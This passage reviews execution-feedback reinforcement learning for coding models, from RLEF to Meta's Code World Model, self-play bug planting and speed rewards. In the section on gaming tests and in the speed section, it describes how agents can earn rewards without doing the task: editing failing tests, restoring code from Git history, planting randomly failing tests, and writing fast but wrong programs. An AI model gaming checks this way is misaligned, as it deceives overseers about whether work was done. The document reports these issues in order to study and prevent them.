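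With Llama 3.1 8B and up to three turns, µCODE raised the score on MBPP from 58.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on HumanEval from 60.4% to 57.9%. The argument also has a gap, because a perfect programmer would not need feedback, but a real model may need an early failure to reveal the case it missed. *MURPHY* gives credit to failed programs for this reason, and it beat µCODE in the *MURPHY* paper's own tests.

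*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger practical case for simpler training. Its method collects multi-turn attempts once, cuts them into partial rollouts, and trains the model to write only the next program, so the model still learns to revise from earlier attempts and feedback. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, a version of Qwen3 8B trained this way reached 34.9% after three revisions. Published results for two full multi-turn methods with the same base model were 30.5% and 33.1%. The training data and settings differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler method is better, but it suggests that RLEF's compute-intensive live rollouts may be avoidable.

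A more basic objection is that multi-turn training may not help at all. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found no obvious advantage over single-turn training when models could revise, and worse results when they could not. Its feedback was much less informative than a failed test with the expected output, so the result is weak evidence about RLEF. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models given single-turn training tended to repeat their first answer when asked to revise, which favors multi-turn training. The results of RLEF's single-turn controls fall between these findings, since feedback helped the 70B model by 5.6 points and the 8B model by only one.

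### When the tests are wrong or missing

Training a model to use feedback can also lead it to follow feedback that is wrong. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that a correct program would fail them. Over eight revisions, their trained Qwen3 model's score fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. An automated judge found 855 cases of the model distorting its program to fit the feedback, up from 229 before training. The model was evidently responding to the content of the feedback, as the random-feedback test had also suggested for RLEF. Adding false tests to the training data cut the number of cases to 85, and the score then rose over the revisions to 50.5%. The same change slightly lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, where the tests were correct.

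RLEF also needs tests, and most programming requests don't come with any. Gehring and colleagues suggested generating them automatically. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) removes a different requirement, running the program. In its "Self-RLEF" variant, the model predicts what its program would print for a given test input and uses the prediction as feedback. Training begins with real execution results, because early predictions may be so poor that the model would learn to ignore them.

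## 2025 and 2026: from contest problems to software agents

On 4 October 2024, Synnaeve wrote on X that RLEF worked for language models "but will lead to world models". A code world model is trained to predict how an action will change a program or computing environment. RLEF had not trained its model to do this. Over the next two years, Synnaeve and colleagues trained models to predict the results of execution. They also moved from contest problems, which need one short program, to software agents, which search an existing project, edit its files and run commands over many turns.

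SWE-RL, from February 2025, was an early step towards agents. Yuxiang Wei led the work, and Synnaeve was a co-author. The method rewarded a model's patch (a set of edits to a project) according to how closely it resembled the developers' own fix. This reward is easy to compute because it doesn't require installing the project or running its tests. But a similar patch can still fail, and the team's next model used similarity only as a fallback when tests failed.

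### Code World Model

Meta released that model, Code World Model, in September 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, and researchers can download it for noncommercial use. Jade Copet was the first author, and Synnaeve was one of three senior core contributors. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) argued that models trained on code as ordinary text learn what programs look like but not what they do. The team therefore added a training stage of five trillion tokens between general training and fine-tuning. Two kinds of execution data made up 30% of this stage.

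Python execution traces record a program's local variables as each line runs. In one of the paper's examples, y starts at 1, and a loop adds y × i to it for i = 0, 1 and 2. Given the code and the inputs, the model has to predict which line runs next and what y becomes: 1, then 2, then 6. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions. They also used the software from RLEF to generate solutions to CodeContests problems, and traced those too.

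The other data came from agents working in containers, isolated environments with a project and everything it needs already installed. The team gave an existing language model either a real bug report or a bug they had introduced, for example by swapping two variables, and the model tried to make the failing tests pass. They collected three million attempts and kept the failed ones, because those also show how the environment responds to commands. Code World Model learned to predict both the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

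### Reinforcement learning over 128 turns

The last training stage used reinforcement learning on software bugs, contest problems and mathematics. For each bug, the agent received a description and four tools, which let it run shell commands, edit files, create files and submit its work. It had up to 128 turns, compared with three in RLEF. The reward was:

- 1 if the patch passed all the hidden tests;
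- 0 if it failed but its similarity to the true patch was above 0.5;
- −1 otherwise.

The team replaced PPO with a version of GRPO, which uses a group of rollouts of the same task instead of a value model. The team used eight rollouts per group. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose two rollouts pass, three fail with a similar patch and three fail with a dissimilar one. If all eight are equally long, the average is −0.125 and the advantages are 1.125, 0.125 and −0.875, respectively.

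If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The similarity reward makes this less common because, even when no rollout fixes a bug, those that edit roughly the right code can score above the others.

Early versions of the model struggled to use the tools without formatting errors. The team trained one with reinforcement learning, collected its best successful rollouts, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 30% to 37% and then 43% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

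The final run did not use RLEF's fixed repair loop. On some contest tasks, the model had one attempt, with up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning and its answer. The training software could still return feedback and allow further attempts, as in RLEF, but the team set the limit to one to leave room for long reasoning. On other contest tasks, the model could use tools to write and run its own tests before answering, and it chose when to run a program and on which inputs.

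### Did predicting execution help?

Code World Model fixed 53.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. It fixed 65.8% when it wrote 16 candidate patches and 40 new tests per bug, and the team used the existing tests and the best of the new ones to choose a patch. Choosing the most common patch without running any tests gave 58.4%.

The score also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. In two harnesses from other developers, the model fixed between 36.0% and 42.6% of the bugs. In the team's own harness, with only shell commands available, it fixed 42.1%. The model had evidently learned, in part, how to use a particular set of tools.

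A smaller experiment tested whether the execution data helped. The team trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures, without the reinforcement learning stage. They measured how well each version predicted the outputs of short Python functions from CruxEval. The pull requests in the table are proposed changes to projects on GitHub.

| Added training data | Outputs predicted (%) | SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed (%) |
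|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent data | 74.5 | 22.1 |

Traces made the model much better at predicting outputs but no better at fixing bugs. Agent data added 3.7 points on bug fixing, which is modest evidence of a benefit because the standard error of a difference between two models on this benchmark is typically around two points. Traces might still help once reinforcement learning begins, as Copet and colleagues hoped, but this experiment did not test that.

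Even when predicting outputs, the full-size model scored higher when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3%) than when it wrote out a full trace (87.7%), although the traces were less than half as long as the reasoning.

Later tests found further limits in Code World Model. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked models to predict whether tests from real projects would pass. Code World Model identified only 21% of the failing tests, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.5. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) found that the model's accuracy on nested text operations fell from 75% with two operations to 25% with five, and attributed this to the way language models split text into tokens. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes models that also respond to debugger commands, such as stepping over a function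 call without showing each line inside it.

Before the release, Meta also assessed whether the model could contribute to catastrophic harm. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model added no frontier risks beyond those of existing AI systems.

### One model that plants and repairs bugs

Training an agent on real bugs requires reports and reliable tests, which take human work to produce. In December 2025, Wei, Sun and colleagues introduced a method in which a model makes its own bugs. They presented it at ICML 2026 in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, with Synnaeve as a middle author. The team started from a version of Code World Model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and trained it in two roles.

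In the planting role, the model receives a project in a container and must find out how to run its tests. It breaks the code, often by removing parts of it or restoring an older version, and then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The training software checks that the tests passed before the change, that enough of them fail afterwards, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. In the repairing role, the same model receives the broken project and the missing test code, which describes what the program should do. The reward for a repair is 1 if all the relevant tests pass and −1 otherwise.

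The planting reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed. For a valid bug that some but not all attempts fix, it is:

r = 1 − 1.8s

The reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds, and 0.1 if half succeed. A valid bug earns −0.8 if every attempt fixes it or none does, and an invalid bug earns −1. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

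Aiming for exactly one success in eight attempts would be risky because, at that success rate, all eight fail about 34% of the time, which gives a reward of −0.8. Wei and colleagues calculated that the best target is a success rate of around 20%.

A simpler reward, which gave 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, worked almost as well as the formula. Wei and colleagues suggested that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn from it what makes a bug suitably hard. Instructions about what kind of bug to plant mattered more. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, and training on these gave the worst results of the three prompts they tried.

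Self-play raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 points and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 more complex problems, by 7.8 points. It also stayed ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same containers but had human-written bug reports and existing tests. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks did not, so the gains carried over to a different task format.

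Self-play improved an agent that could already repair software. The starting model had learned from successful repairs of human-reported bugs during the fine-tuning rounds for Code World Model, so the result does not show that an agent can learn software repair without human data.

### How agents can game the tests

RLEF's private tests guarded against copied answers, but an agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to earn a reward without doing the task. For example, it could edit a failing test to make it pass. Wei and colleagues therefore restored the original test files before scoring each repair.

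An agent could also find the code from before the bug in the project's Git history, which stores earlier versions, and copy it back. To prevent this, the team deleted the history and started a new one from the broken code. The problem was not specific to self-play, as Jacob Kahn, a core contributor to Code World Model, had reported similar loopholes in SWE-bench in 2025.

The planting role is harder to secure. Wei and colleagues described how a test that passes at random 20% of the time would give the planter close to its best possible average reward whatever the repairer did, and the repairer would learn nothing useful. Forbidding random tests would not be enough, because the planter could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code to hide it.

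This analysis was theoretical and did not describe what the trained model did. But it limits the comparison with systems such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. In those games, training aims to find the best strategy, whereas a planter that found its best strategy would stop the repairer from improving. Wei and colleagues recommended basing the bugs on many real projects and keeping the planter close to its original instructions.

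### Speed as a reward

Tests can also measure how fast a program runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (July 2026), Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, with Synnaeve as last author, used problems from CodeContests to train models to write programs that were both correct and fast. Under their strict measure, a program counts only if it is correct and ranks in the fastest half of human solutions to the same problem.

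Code World Model reached 30.7% on this measure with ordinary training for correctness and 50.4% with the best speed reward, while the share of correct programs stayed at about 70%. Part of the gain came from better tests, since training for correctness on the improved tests reached 35.6%. The remaining 15 points or so came from rewarding speed.

The team had first tried giving a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a higher reward the faster its correct programs ran, but its score on the strict measure rose only from 18.0% to 18.9%. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so timing errors of a few hundredths of a second could outweigh real differences between programs. When the tests ran on the same machines as the training, competing work shifted an unchanged program's speed ranking by 41 percentile points on average. GRPO learns from differences between rollouts, so it could reward a program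 that only measured as faster by chance.

The team made three main changes:

- They added tests with large inputs, which take longer and separate fast programs from slow ones.
- They ran the tests on separate machines, with each execution isolated from other work.
- They replaced the raw time with a yes-or-no reward, which in the best version required a correct program that ranked in the top 30% of human solutions.

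Combining correctness and speed in a single condition also prevented the model from gaming the reward with fast but wrong programs. When the team rewarded the two separately, the 7B model wrote correct programs 35.8% of the time, compared with 46.2% under the combined condition. Rewarding speed alone reduced its share of correct programs to zero.

The model received no feedback while it worked, as in the one-attempt contest tasks for Code World Model. It had to choose a fast method from the problem statement alone, and execution was used only to score the result.

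### RLEF's place in the move to agents

RLEF has most clearly influenced Meta's own work and studies of multi-turn training. Copet and colleagues reused RLEF's software to generate contest solutions for Code World Model, and cited RLEF as earlier work that kept generating rollouts while the model's weights changed. MURPHY and µCODE used RLEF as a point of comparison.

RLEF's influence on software agents is harder to establish. Wei and colleagues called SWE-RL the first open reinforcement learning method for software engineering tasks. Gehring and Synnaeve co-wrote the same group's self-play paper, but it does not cite RLEF. Chambon and colleagues credited CodeRL with introducing training on unit tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO, which both projects used.

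Other groups also trained agents on the results of running code. The DeepSWE team used only reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter agent in containers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral released models with extensive training on software engineering tasks. This does not mean that their developers drew on RLEF, since rewarding programs that pass tests was already an established idea. RLEF's more distinctive contribution was evidence that training could make a model use feedback within an attempt.

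In late 2026, the strongest coding agents often complete work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and leading AI labs use them to write most of their code. People still have to set the goals and check the results, because an agent can pass its tests without doing what its users wanted.
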